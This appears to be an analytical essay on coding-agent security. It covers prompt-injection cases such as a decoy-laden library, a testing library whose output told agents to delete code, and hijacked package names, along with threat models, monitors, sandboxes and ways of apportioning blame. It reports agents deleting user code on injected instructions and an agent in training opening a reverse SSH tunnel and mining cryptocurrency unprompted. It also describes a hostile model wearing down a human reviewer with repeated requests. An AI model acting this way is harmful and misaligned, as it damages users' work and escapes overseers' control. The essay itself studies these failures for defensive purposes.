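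The agents had taken a precaution, but it failed because the attacker had anticipated it. Milanov and Khlaaf had noticed that Claude Code often inspects a program before running it, so they added decoy material that made this one look harmless. They designed the decoy for Claude Code, but it also worked on Codex unchanged. When they asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the library contained any prompt injections, neither model found them.

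An attacker can also test his material on the same models his victims use, revising the parts they flag until they flag nothing. When an agent fails to notice such an attack, it is partly because the attacker has already discarded the versions the agent would have caught.

The AI Now Institute argues that language models cannot distinguish untrusted data from safe instructions because of how they are designed, and that organisations should keep agents out of cyber defence and critical infrastructure. It also expects human approval to help little, because people under time pressure tire of the requests and defer to the machine.

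The experiment supports only part of this, since it shows that several recent models fell for one carefully prepared attack. Claude Code's response to jqwik shows that a model can sometimes recognise a hostile instruction in what it reads, although jqwik's was crude. Confusing data with instructions was also probably not the main problem in *Friendly Fire*. The added passage described a way to check the library for security problems, as the user had asked, and did not order the agent to do anything against the user's wishes. A model that never took orders from a file would still have to rely on documentation for facts about a project, including how to test it, and so might still have run the program. The agents' mistake was to trust a description written by the party they were supposed to be investigating.

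*Friendly Fire* is partly a case of missed warning signs. None of geopy's own code used the added program, and a library for looking up locations has little need for a prebuilt security tool. An agent that asked why the program was there would have had reason to be suspicious, even if it didn't recognise any injected text.

### The confused deputy

Security researchers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that someone tricks into misusing its authority. Norm Hardy introduced the term in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which recounts an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could use a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler had permission to write in a protected folder because it kept usage statistics there. Customers could also choose a file in which the compiler would store debugging information.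 One customer gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The customer didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

The compiler had authority from both the company and the customer. When it tried to open a file, the request didn't show which of them it was acting for. Hardy's remedy was a system of capabilities, in which a reference to a file also carries permission to use it. A customer could then have directed the compiler only to files he was allowed to change.

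Of the cases above, jqwik fits this pattern best. The maintainer supplied only words and could not delete files on a stranger's computer, but the agent could, because its user had given it access. 0DIN's attack and *Friendly Fire* also fit, because in both the attacker proposed an action and the agent used the user's authority to carry it out. But Hardy's compiler did the damage itself, while the agents in these two attacks started another program that ran with the user's authority. After that, the attacker no longer needed the agent, and it would have made no difference if the agent had realised its mistake.

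The documentation study fits the confused deputy pattern less well. An attacker who registers an abandoned package name need not communicate with the agent, because an honest company has already given the agent that name. The result is similar, since the agent still lends the user's authority to a stranger, but here the agent is deceived about what the name refers to. The Cursor extension does not fit, because no deputy stood between the attacker and the machine. It was a Trojan horse, the much older trick of hiding a harmful program inside one that looks useful.

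Hardy's compiler could not be suspicious, so nobody would ask whether it should have known better. A language model, however, can read an instruction to delete the user's code and recognise that the user would object. Calling an agent a confused deputy therefore explains how an attacker obtained authority he lacked, but not whether the agent should have noticed.

His remedy is also harder to apply to agents. The compiler received the file name separately, so a system of capabilities could attach the customer's permission to it. A model's request to run a command depends on everything in its input, including the user's task and the stranger's README, and the harness cannot reliably determine which text prompted the request.

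The problem grows when agents work in teams. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025), Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov studied systems in which a coordinating program, the orchestrator, passes work between specialised agents, such as one that reads web pages and another that runs code. When the agents used OpenAI's GPT-4o, hostile web content caused the system to run malicious code in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on the orchestrator. Some combinations of model and orchestrator ran it in every trial. The attacks could succeed even when the individual agents resisted prompt injection or refused harmful actions.

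That last finding matters for judging what an agent could have known. An agent that runs code may never see the web page where the attack began, only a request from another part of its own system, which it has good reason to trust. It may see no sign of the attack, even though an agent earlier in the chain had the hostile text in its input. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems, but newer models do not remove this difference in what each agent can see.

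### What a careful developer would have done

If a company's official documentation names a package, most careful developers would install it. Heaton describes such install commands as ones a developer would run without thinking. Some organisations with strict security rules would first check who owns the package and when it was published, which would probably have exposed Hertz's packages. But it is hard to call an agent negligent for skipping a check that competent professionals usually skip too. People are no more cautious with copied skills. The tool in Aikido's case asks for permission before it downloads a package, and most people agree. In the Cursor case, the agent may have done nothing that can be compared with a developer's conduct, because choosing the extension was the developer's job.

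0DIN's project is harder to judge. Many developers would have run the suggested set-up command, especially late in the day when the program would not start. A careful developer would have opened a stranger's script before running it. He might have accepted a script that downloaded something from the project's own website, but he would probably have stopped at one that executed the contents of a domain name record. By that standard the agent was somewhat negligent, but it was reckless only if it had read the script and understood what it would do.

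The agents that obeyed the jqwik message did worse than almost any human would have. A developer watching the screen would not have seen the message, and one who did see it would have known that a testing library's output is no reason to delete their work. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, since the maintainer aimed the message at a weakness that only agents have. Still, an agent that deletes its user's code because a library's output included an instruction to do so has failed at something the user could reasonably take for granted.

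The agents in *Friendly Fire* should be held to a stricter standard because their task was itself a security review. Someone checking whether a library is dangerous should assume that its documentation may be false. A competent reviewer would have read the files without running them, or run them only on an isolated machine with nothing worth stealing on it. The decoy might have fooled that reviewer too, but they probably wouldn't have risked their own computer. Although the agents deserve credit for inspecting the program, they are partly responsible for running it where they did. The user shares that responsibility, having started the review on that machine.

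There are two reasons to hold agents to a higher standard than developers. The first is that an agent can read a short script in seconds, while a person might need several minutes. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure, blame rises as the safer alternative gets easier, so failing to read the script may be less excusable in an agent than in a tired developer. The second is that copies of a model share the same habits. A developer who installs packages carelessly endangers his own projects, but a model with the same habit endangers every company that uses it, and an attack that works on one copy is likely to work on many others.

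Checks are a small burden only if they rarely stop harmless work. One of the defences in Joos and Pradel's tests refused most harmless tool calls, and users would soon switch off an agent that did the same. A reasonable standard would have the agent read any script from an unfamiliar project before running it, and look up a package's age and owner before installing it for the first time. Both checks are quick and seldom interfere with harmless software. They would have given an agent good grounds to stop in 0DIN's demonstration and probably in Hertz's study, but a decoy as well prepared as the one in *Friendly Fire* could still get past them.

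## Threat models that assume the model is benign

In most of these cases, an outsider tricked the agent. Much research on agent security likewise makes the benign-model assumption, which is that the model itself does not aim to cause harm and that danger comes from outside. Someone investigating Dana's stolen key would want to find out, among other things, whether the model intended harm, and this assumption rules that out in advance.

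### What a threat model contains

A threat model lists the assets a system has to protect, the adversary it has to protect them from, and what that adversary can and cannot do. It also lists the parts of the system that are assumed to work correctly. Security engineers call these parts the trusted computing base, and if one of them fails, the conclusions of the analysis are no longer guaranteed to hold.

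For Dana's laptop, the assets are the cloud key and her files. The adversary is the person who got into the *ledgerparse* author's account. He can publish any code under that package's name and receive data on his own server, but he cannot reach the laptop directly or alter the model. The trusted parts include the operating system, the harness and pip. Changing one of these assumptions can change the conclusion. An analyst who also trusted the package index to deliver only what honest authors wrote would conclude that the theft could not happen.

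The model is the hardest item to place, since strangers can turn it into a confused deputy.

### Four versions of the assumption

Goel calls agents "benign but fallible", meaning that they act as their training and instructions direct but can misread a request, make errors or be misled by hostile text. He also assumes that the machines and services around them function as designed. That leaves excess authority as the main explanation for harm. In one of his test cases, which had no attacker, an agent whose task required only reading and writing files ran shell commands in four of ten runs. Removing shell access stopped this. Filtering injected instructions out of a repository worked less well, reducing unsafe runs from nine in ten to five.

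*What Guides the Agent?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the user is trustworthy and the agent is "honest but vulnerable": it does not deliberately work against its user, but it may mistake a stranger's text for an instruction. The paper's defence, AttnLocate, uses the model's attention, the internal weights that govern how much each piece of input contributes to the output. A small trained network searches those weights for outside text that guided a tool call. If it finds none, the software allows the call. Otherwise, the software looks up who supplied the text and classes the call as malicious if that supplier has less authority than the call requires. Averaged over ten agent set-ups, AttnLocate caught 93.4% of unauthorised calls and raised false alarms on 6.7% of the others.

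In designing their defence, AgentBouncer, Joos and Pradel trust the user, the harness, the core of the operating system, the installed system tools and the model provider. They do not trust added tools, the project or other files in the development environment. They write that the model is not malicious but is "prone to misalignment", to making things up and to manipulation. Misalignment usually means a bad disposition, so they presumably assume only that the model has no plan of its own to defeat AgentBouncer.

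AgentBouncer intercepts system calls, the requests that running programs make to the operating system, such as to open a file. A fixed list of permissions and a store of earlier decisions settle nearly all of them. A language model judges the rest based on whether the request is safe and whether the task needs it. Because AgentBouncer checks system calls rather than the transcript, it could catch a script like the one in *ledgerparse*. In one test, hostile code read a configuration file and tried to upload it to a stranger's server. The language model usually allowed the read but always blocked the upload. Across 340 attacks, the success rate fell from 99.41% to 10.59%.

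In *AgentSecBench*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) make the weakest claim about the model, writing that it "need not be malicious" and treating it as a component with random behaviour that receives input controlled by an adversary. They focus on the difference between annotation and enforcement. Annotation labels untrusted text as mere data but leaves it in the model's input. Enforcement removes the forbidden secret or command before the model receives it, or blocks the forbidden action afterwards.

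The tests used two very small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, and an attack counted as successful if an exact marker appeared in the output. With no defence, 18 of 48 attacks succeeded. With labels around the hostile text, 21 did, but the difference is too small to show that labels make attacks more successful. When a combination of filters removed every marker first, none succeeded. Exact markers make scoring reliable, but they miss secrets that the model paraphrases.

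| Threat model | Trusted | Not trusted | Harms that fall out of view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel | The agent's aims; infrastructure that works as designed | Prompts, repository content and other outside data | Bugs in the infrastructure; poisoned training; a model with aims of its own |
| Gao and colleagues | The user; the agent's honesty | Everyone who supplies outside text or tools | A malicious user; harmful calls that no outside text prompted; harm hidden in code that a permitted call runs |
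| Joos and Pradel | The user, harness, operating system and model provider; the absence of malice in the model | Added tools, the project and its dependencies, other files | A malicious user; a corrupted harness or provider; departures from the task that do no direct harm |
| Alpay and Alpay | The system's instructions, the user's request, the defence and the model's weights | Retrieved documents and tool output | Tampering with the model; paraphrased leaks; harmful actions that carry no marker |

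A defence may also stop harms outside its threat model. AgentBouncer would probably stop a model that tried to delete system files on its own initiative, since it checks the deletion regardless of what prompted it. But all 340 attacks in its evaluation began with an attacker, so the 10.59% figure doesn't show how well it would perform against harmful actions that the model initiates.

### The argument for assuming a benign model

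The case for the assumption rests on three premises:

1. If the model's aims are held fixed, researchers can isolate the environment's contribution to a harm.
2. The assumption permits guarantees that do not depend on the model's values.
3. It fits most of the attacks that agents face at present.

Isolating one cause has a real benefit. Alpay and Alpay paired each hostile document with a harmless version and gave both to the models. No marker appeared in any of the 288 harmless runs, so the hostile text must have caused the violations in the others. But this conclusion depends on the paired runs, because the harmless ones would have revealed any forbidden actions the models produced unprompted.

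Some models break rules even when no one is attacking them. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) tested two open models on 13 office and industrial tasks, with tools for actions such as sending email and changing settings. With no attack and no defence, Qwen2.5-1.5B broke the rules in 40% of runs, while the larger Qwen2.5-7B never did. These were presumably a weak model's mistakes, but anyone who assumed that all danger came from outside would have blamed attackers for them. Aljumaily and colleagues avoided this error by counting a model as obeying an attack only when its call matched the attacker's. Researchers can therefore measure the model's own contribution to harm, although harmless runs will not expose a model that misbehaves only in conditions they never tried.

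The premise about guarantees undermines the conclusion it is meant to support, because a guarantee that holds whatever the model values also holds for a hostile model, so there is no need to assume a benign one. Assuming a benign model does allow defences that rely on the model's cooperation and need fewer resources.

A bound that Alpay and Alpay prove shows where that reliance can hide. The probability that a forbidden action is carried out is at most

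r × (q + (1 − q) × δ)

Here q is the share of cases in which the forbidden item stays visible to the model, and δ is the chance that the model produces the item when nothing in its input mentions it. The last factor, r, is the share of forbidden proposals that a final check fails to stop. If q is 0.1, δ is 0.01 and r is 0.05, the bound is about 0.5%. A small δ is reasonable for a model that is not disposed to take the forbidden action. But a model disposed to send Dana's key to a stranger could propose it without any document suggesting it, so δ could be close to 1, which would raise the bound to about 5%. Even 5% is optimistic, because a hostile model could look for proposals that the check tends to miss.

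AgentBouncer similarly relies on the agent's cooperation. Its judging model reads the agent's explanation of each tool call, and a hostile agent could write a misleading one. Joos and Pradel found a mild version of this problem with injected text. Attacks succeeded 14.12% of the time when the attacker's justification was in the task description, compared with 7.06% when it was not.

Human approval also depends on the agent's good faith. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a reviewer who at first catches 90% of improper requests. An agent that makes one improper request by mistake has a 10% chance of approval, but one that asks again after each refusal has a 1 − 0.9ⁿ chance of approval within n requests, which passes 90% at the 22nd. In the simulation, a hostile model facing only this reviewer obtained a severe action in 92.6% of episodes when the reviewer never tired, and in every episode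 when fatigue was included. Allowing only one request per episode reduced the figure to 17.3%. The reviewer's error rates are invented, but repeated requests would work against any reviewer who makes mistakes and can be asked without limit.

The assumption that the model is benign fits attacks by outsiders well. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by academic and industry researchers, analyses eleven attacks on real products, all by outsiders. In one, a prompt hidden in a code file instructed Claude Code to read secret keys and send them out inside the address lookup triggered by the network command "ping", which Anthropic had mistakenly allowed to run without approval. Because the paper deliberately concentrates on external adversaries, its list cannot show how common such attacks are.

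In March 2026 Anthropic listed four reasons why a coding agent might do something dangerous: overeagerness, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a misaligned model. It wrote of a model pursuing its own goal, "We don't currently see this in practice", but the break-ins during security tests later that year make that remark harder to rely on. Even taken at face value, the list only partly supports the assumption that the model is benign. Anthropic tuned its classifier for dangerous actions to overeagerness and honest mistakes, neither of which involves an attacker, because its internal tests had supplied examples of both.

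NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency, lists three kinds of risk: attacks through hostile data, models with planted backdoors, and "uncompromised models" that threaten security anyway, for instance by pursuing misaligned objectives. The request is not evidence of how often the third kind occurs, but it suggests that a threat model covering only attacks no longer covers the whole subject.

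### A key that never enters the sandbox

Some defences don't depend on the model having good intentions. *How we contain Claude across products* (Anthropic, May 2026) gives a simple example. If a credential never enters the sandbox, no user, inventive model or attacker can cause it to leak from there.

Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, used one version of this design. According to InfoQ (2026), the agent originally ran in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files. The user chose one folder to share with the virtual machine, and the credentials stayed outside, in the real computer's password store. Anthropic later moved the harness out of the virtual machine to improve reliability, but code still runs inside it.

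Suppose Dana had used such a set-up and shared only the invoicing project. The attacker's script would search the virtual machine's home folder and find no key. An agent that had ignored the warning in the README would get the same result. So would an agent that wanted the key and wrote its own program to search for it, because that program would also run inside the virtual machine. The result depends on where the key is and what the commands can reach, not on what the model wants.

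*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this reasoning. Its central proof covers every way the agent might behave, even if the model is hostile. The proof assumes that the enforcing software intercepts every relevant effect and interprets it correctly. If it also assumed a benign model, it would cover only well-meaning behaviour, and its users would first have to establish that their model was well-meaning.

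Such a guarantee can be quite narrow. Keeping the key outside the sandbox protects the key but not the invoices in the shared folder. InfoQ reports that a malicious file got Claude to upload users' files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The network rules allowed the upload because Anthropic's address was on the approved list. Anthropic then added a proxy, a program that relays network requests. It accepts only the access token issued to the virtual machine, so an attacker's account no longer works. Tasks that need the key are even harder to secure. If Dana asks her agent to tidy up the cloud storage, some program outside the sandbox has to use the key on the agent's behalf, and a hostile agent could then delete everything without seeing the key.

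### Where the assumption misleads

People using a threat model built around attackers tend to classify an agent's reckless acts as attacks. If Dana's agent had ignored the README warning, an incident report would still correctly call the theft a supply-chain attack, but it would give the developer no reason to examine the model's disregard for warnings.

The measurements also fail to separate a model that was fooled from one that recognised the danger and obeyed. Gao and colleagues' rule gives both the same label because it classes a call by who supplied the guiding text. In Joos and Pradel's experiments, the agent started the harmful code in 98.53% of the runs with AgentBouncer switched on. The attack success rate then depends on whether the defence blocked the effect. That rate is the right number for comparing defences, but it does not measure how many of those agents had noticed something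 suspicious.

The assumption also encourages analysts to accept the operator's description of the environment. Suppose Dana's employer configures the harness to tell the agent that it is on a disposable test machine where all credentials are fake. The description is false because someone copied the configuration from another project. The agent finds the key, takes it for a dummy and uses it in a way that damages real data. The false description came from the operator, so Gao and colleagues' method would find no unauthorised text. An analyst who accepted Goel's premise that the infrastructure functions as designed would be inclined to blame excess authority. The agent did have too much authority, but that does not explain why it thought using the key was harmless. The false description might excuse the agent entirely or only in part, depending on what else it could see.

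The most serious danger these threat models omit is one that the model itself creates. *Let It Flow* (2025), which describes the training of an agent model called ROME, reports one such case. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the team's training servers, including probes of the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team suspected a badly configured network or an intruder, as most security engineers would.

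The violations recurred over several training runs. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records, the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The agent had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, an outgoing connection through which an outside computer can gain access. It had also diverted processors from training to cryptocurrency mining. The agent had not been prompted to do either, and its tasks did not require them. The records establish where these actions began, but not what the agent wanted from them, if anything.

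Goel cites the ROME incident as an example of an agent with inherited credentials and too much authority. He places it in a scenario where the agent "faithfully executes requests", yet *Let It Flow* reports that nobody had requested a tunnel. Tighter permissions would have limited the damage either way, so his practical advice stands. But he describes a model that acted unprompted as if it were obedient and had too much access. A developer who accepted that description would have little reason to change the training.

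The opposite assumption is that the model may itself be the adversary and may use every power its environment gives it.

### Dropping both assumptions

A threat model need not assume that the AI model is either benign or misaligned. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as untrusted, which it says "neither assumes nor excludes" misalignment. The aim is to prevent prohibited actions whatever their cause. A reference monitor, a component that the model cannot bypass, checks every request against a written policy and permits or refuses it. Operating systems already treat ordinary programs this way. For example, a word processor needs permission to open a protected file even when there is no reason to think the program is malicious.

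Even a well-meaning model can mistake data for instructions. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026), no amount of training can rule this out, because any record in the model's input of who wrote which words can be forged.

Tests by Aljumaily and colleagues suggest that a monitor can make attack success depend much less on the model's inclinations. In a simulation, they varied how readily the model obeys hostile text. When the only defence was a warning in the prompt, attack success ranged from 2.2% to 98.2%. With their strictest monitor, which limits each permission to what the current task needs, it ranged from 0.5% to 7.7%. In runs with real models, Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's action in 84% of cases behind this monitor, but only 7.7% of attacks succeeded. By stopping unauthorised calls, the monitor also helped the error-prone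 Qwen2.5-1.5B complete 71% of its harmless tasks instead of 50%. These models were small and the attacks were fixed, so the exact rates will not carry over to current systems.

A strict policy can prevent an agent from finishing much of its work when tasks are unpredictable. Joos and Pradel tested AgentBouncer without its judging model, so that it refused everything not on the fixed list. No attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 8.24% of its software tasks, down from 72.94%. The list did not allow it to write to the project it was supposed to repair. Aljumaily and colleagues saw almost no such loss, probably because they had written their 13 tasks in advance and knew which permissions each required. A strict policy would therefore interfere little with a company's agent that handles the same refund form all day, but it would block more of what Dana needs, because Dana may ask for anything.

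Someone also has to write the policy. People state their wishes in ordinary language, and a rule such as "do not share sensitive data" does not define which data is sensitive. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes reliably translating such wishes into enforceable rules as an unsolved problem. Using a language model to do it would bring back the kind of unpredictable component that the monitor was supposed to replace. Gaps in the policy also increase the harm that a hostile model could do. When Aljumaily and colleagues gave each rule a one-in-five chance of being missing, the average harm more than doubled, from 0.69 to 1.62 on a ten-point scale.

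Such an analysis moves trust from the model to the enforcing software. Of 33 workable attack variants, a simple list of permitted tools would have let through 27, while the strictest monitor would have let through one. The quality of the enforcing code therefore matters as much as the decision to have a monitor, but outsiders can seldom judge that quality. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, complains that makers of sandboxes rarely document them thoroughly, though he praises Anthropic's account of its own. Capable agents may also find routes that the designers overlooked. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes breakouts so far to incomplete enforcement. That is fair, but complete enforcement is difficult when large shared services are inside the boundary.

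Some harm remains possible even if the policy and the code are sound. In the runs with real models, every attack that passed the strictest monitor occurred in the same task, where the agent was allowed to write a report on pressure readings and wrote a false one. Checking the request more carefully would not have helped, because the action was permitted and only the report's content was wrong. In such cases, the user again depends on the model's honesty and competence.

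A cause-neutral analysis also discards information. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* defines security violations to exclude prohibited actions that the monitor blocks, and Anthropic likewise blocks dangerous actions in the same way whichever of its four causes produced them. Blocking the upload is enough to protect Dana's key, but the model may have attempted it because it obeyed a line in a README, mistook the server for a legitimate one, or wanted the key to leak. Each cause calls for a different change to the model, yet the monitor's log entry could be identical for all three.

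## Dividing a harm between agent and environment

After a theft like Dana's, her employer will probably ask how much of it was the agent's doing. The question could be about causation, meaning what the theft depended on, or about blame, which also depends on what the agent could have known. For example, a warning in the README can change how much the agent is to blame without changing its part in the theft.

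### What caused the theft

The usual starting point is the but-for test, under which something caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Three factors in Dana's story clearly pass this test. Installing *ledgerparse* would have been harmless if the attacker had not published the poisoned version. The attacker's script would not have run if the agent had not requested the installation, and it would have found nothing to steal if the key had not been in a folder that any command could read.

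Dana's approval of network access also passes the test, as does her decision to try the project. The test therefore picks out more causes than anyone would want to hold responsible, and it doesn't rank them. It also ignores motive, since the agent's request passes even in the version where the model wanted the key to leak. Most people would still call the poisoned package "the" cause. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refinement that may explain why. It considers how normal each event is, which is known to affect the causes people name, and installing a package is much more normal than hiding a theft in one.

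The but-for test gives the wrong answer when a second cause would have produced the same harm without the first. Suppose Dana was watching the screen and would have typed the install command herself if the agent had not requested it. She would have lost the key either way, so the agent's request fails the test, although it plainly led to the theft.

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed a definition that handles such cases in *Causes and Explanations* (2005). The analyst describes the situation with variables, such as whether the agent installs the package, and with equations that determine each variable from the others. In outline, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

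1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some way of setting the other variables, called a contingency, under which the outcome depends on the event. Under that contingency the event must still produce the outcome, even if the analyst returns variables on the path between them to their actual values.
3. The event includes nothing superfluous.

The agent's request now counts as a cause, because the theft depends on it under the contingency that Dana would not have stepped in. Dana's readiness to type the command does not count. It would have led to the theft if the agent had not made the request, but she never typed anything, and once the analyst restores that fact, her readiness no longer produces a theft. The second half of condition 2 excludes backup causes like this that never came into play.

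This definition is the most influential, but it is still disputed. Halpern revised it again in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), and *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) compares twelve formal definitions and recommends a rival. The dispute matters little for Dana's original story, because anything that passes the but-for test is also a cause under Halpern and Pearl's definition.

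### Degrees of responsibility

Causation in this sense is all or nothing. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a degree of responsibility:

responsibility = 1 / (1 + k)

A cause scores 1/(k + 1), where k is the fewest other changes needed to make it decisive. Anything that is not a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter's vote is decisive and scores 1. If the result is 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each vote scores 1/6.

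In Dana's original story, the poisoned package, the agent's request and the exposed key were all necessary for the theft. Each was decisive without any other change, so each scores 1/(1 + 0), or 1. The scores add up to 3, so they are not shares of the theft.

Now suppose the project also depends on a second package, *taxtable*, which a different attacker has independently poisoned with a script that copies the same key. Either script alone would have been enough to copy the key. The malicious lines in *ledgerparse* become decisive only after one change, making *taxtable* clean, so they score 1/2, and the lines in *taxtable* score 1/2 for the same reason. The exposed key still scores 1, because moving it would have stopped both scripts from copying it.

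The first attacker did the same thing in both stories, but his score halved when there was a second attacker, so the score would be a strange basis for punishing him. The agent's score also depends on how the analyst describes its conduct. If one command installed both packages, that command scores 1, but if the agent installed them with separate commands, each scores 1/2.

The story in which Dana would have stepped in is harder to score. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. Her throw scores 1 if the analyst may consider a situation where Billy throws accurately but misses, and 1/2 if that situation is too unreasonable to allow. Likewise, the agent's request scores 1 if we can suppose that Dana was ready to type the command but somehow did not, and 1/2 otherwise. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual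 Causation and the Art of Modeling*, accept that judgments of actual causation are subjective in this way because they depend on the choice of model. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) suggests that the number itself may mean nothing but can still rank causes by relevance.

The scores are more useful for designing protection. Chockler and Halpern propose them as a measure of fault tolerance, meaning how many failures a system can survive. Suppose three barriers each suffice to keep Dana's key safe. Each barrier then scores 1/3 for the key's safety, and the key stays safe if any two fail. If one barrier scores 1, the key depends on it alone.

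### Blame depends on what the agent could have known

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately. They take the situations an agent considers possible before it acts, work out how responsible its action would be in each, and average the results by probability:

blame = sum over situations of (probability × responsibility)

In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. After they all fire, the marksman with live bullets has responsibility 1 for the death and the other nine have responsibility 0, but each of the ten has blame 1/10.

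Suppose ten copies of Dana's agent each install a different new package without looking inside, and one package turns out to be poisoned. Only one copy helped to cause a theft, but all ten are equally to blame because they did the same thing on the same information. A developer who examines only the run that ended in a theft will think that one copy made a mistake, when all ten have the same habit.

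Like Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's later measure, this one depends on whose probabilities the analyst uses. The request's responsibility is 1 whenever the package is poisoned, so with the invented figures used earlier for a careful agent, its blame is 0.3 after the warning and 0.0001 without it. The later measure gave 0.27 for the first case because it allowed for the effort of reading the script. Chockler and Halpern also consider what the agent believes after the event. By then it may know about the theft, so its blame would be close to 1, but that standard would condemn any agent with bad luck.

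Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their definition does not consider intentions. An agent that is certain of the theft has a blame of 1 whether it wants the theft or merely accepts it. Another agent might install unfamiliar packages hoping that one of them leaks a key. If it correctly puts the chance at one in ten thousand, its blame for each installation is 0.0001, the same as an innocent agent's, so a low score does not show that an agent meant well.

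### The risk from a year of installations

Everything so far concerns a theft that has already happened. Before any theft happens, the employer can ask how many to expect and which change would prevent the most.

Take some invented numbers. The company's agents consider 10,000 package installations a year, and 0.1% of the packages are malicious, which makes 10. The agents run 90% of those, or 9. The sandbox stops most of the malicious scripts, but 20% escape containment and do harm:

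10,000 × 0.001 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 1.8 harms a year

| Change | Malicious packages met | Run by an agent | Harms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9 | 1.8 |
| Half as many installations (5,000) | 5 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| Half the proportion malicious (0.05%) | 5 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| Agents run half as many of them (45%) | 10 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| Half as many escape containment (10%) | 10 | 9 | 0.9 |
| The last three changes together | 5 | 2.25 | 0.225 |

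Halving any one factor halves the harm, so the 90% figure being much larger than the 20% figure does not make the agents the greater contributor.

Two changes that prevent the same number of harms can differ greatly in difficulty and side effects. Halving the agents' factor would require them to refuse 55% of malicious packages instead of 10%, while halving the sandbox's factor would require it to stop 90% of scripts instead of 80%. If the more cautious agents also refused 5% of harmless packages, they would block about 500 legitimate installations a year to prevent 0.9 harms. Moving the keys out of reach might prevent more thefts without interrupting anyone.

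### Why a product has no natural shares

The reductions in the table can't be read as each factor's share of the harm. Halving any one factor, through better packages, better agents or better containment, prevents 0.9 of the 1.8 harms, or half, but the three separate reductions add up to 2.7. Measuring shares by removing a factor entirely has the same problem, because removing any one would prevent all 1.8 harms, so each factor would account for 100%.

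Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate, as they often do, the share of deaths that would disappear if a risk factor did. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* cites such shares for deaths from oesophageal cancer: 39.1% for smoking, 31.8% for alcohol, 19.0% for a diet low in fruit, 18.6% for high body mass and 7.3% for chewing tobacco. These total 115.8% because a death that required more than one factor, such as both smoking and drinking, counts towards each.

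To avoid double counting, the company can make the improvements one after another and credit each with the further harms it prevents. *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* describes this method for public health. If the company first halves the proportion of malicious packages, it prevents 0.9 harms. Making the agents more careful then prevents another 0.45, and better containment another 0.225. The credits add up to the total prevented, 1.575, but they depend on the order. The same work on the agents would be credited with 0.9 if it came first and 0.225 if it came last.

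The geneticist Richard Lewontin argues in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974) that when causes interact to produce a single event, we can't meaningfully say how much each contributed. If two men lay bricks, we can count each man's bricks. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't tell who contributed more by comparing the volumes of mortar and brick. An agent's request and a poisoned package interact in the same way, since neither produces any part of the theft alone.

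Lewontin was criticising a common substitute, which is to ask how much of the variation in a trait is due to genes and how much to environment. The answer depends on which genes and environments are in the sample. The same would be true of agents. A laboratory that ran ten models on one badly configured machine would attribute every systematic difference in theft rates to the models, while a laboratory that ran one model on ten machines would attribute every such difference to the machines. Both could be right about their own experiments, but neither would have measured how much the agent contributes to thefts in general.

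### The Shapley value

If people insist on shares, the best-known method is the Shapley value, which economists devised to divide a surplus among producers who had earned it together. It adds the participants one at a time, records how much each addition changes the total, and averages over every possible order. *MACIE* (2025), which applies the method to groups of AI agents, gives the formula:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

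Here n is the number of participants, and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out participant i. v(S) is the total that group S produces, and the fraction in front is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Here the participants are the malicious packages, the agents' willingness to run them and the gaps in containment, and an absent participant has a value of zero. Any one or two of them produce no harm, and all three together produce 1.8. If they are added one at a time, the last adds the whole 1.8. Each is last in two of the six possible orders, so each is assigned a third of the harm, or 0.6.

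The three shares are equal because the method's symmetry rule requires equal shares for participants who make the same difference to every group. In a product where every factor is necessary, all the participants meet that condition, so the equal shares don't measure who did more.

The agents' share also depends on what the analyst counts as a participant, even if nothing about the agents changes. If she treats packages and containment together as "the environment", the agents' share rises to a half. If she splits containment into file access and network access, it falls to a quarter.

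The agents' share also depends on the baseline. So far, the baseline has been that the agents run no malicious packages, but an analyst could reasonably compare them with careful developers instead. If careful developers would have run 60% of the malicious packages, they would have caused 10 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 1.2 harms. The agents therefore add only 0.6, and only when the other two factors are present. Their Shapley share is a third of that, or 0.2 harms, while the packages and the containment receive 0.8 each. This more lenient baseline reduces the agents' share of the harm from 33% to 11%.

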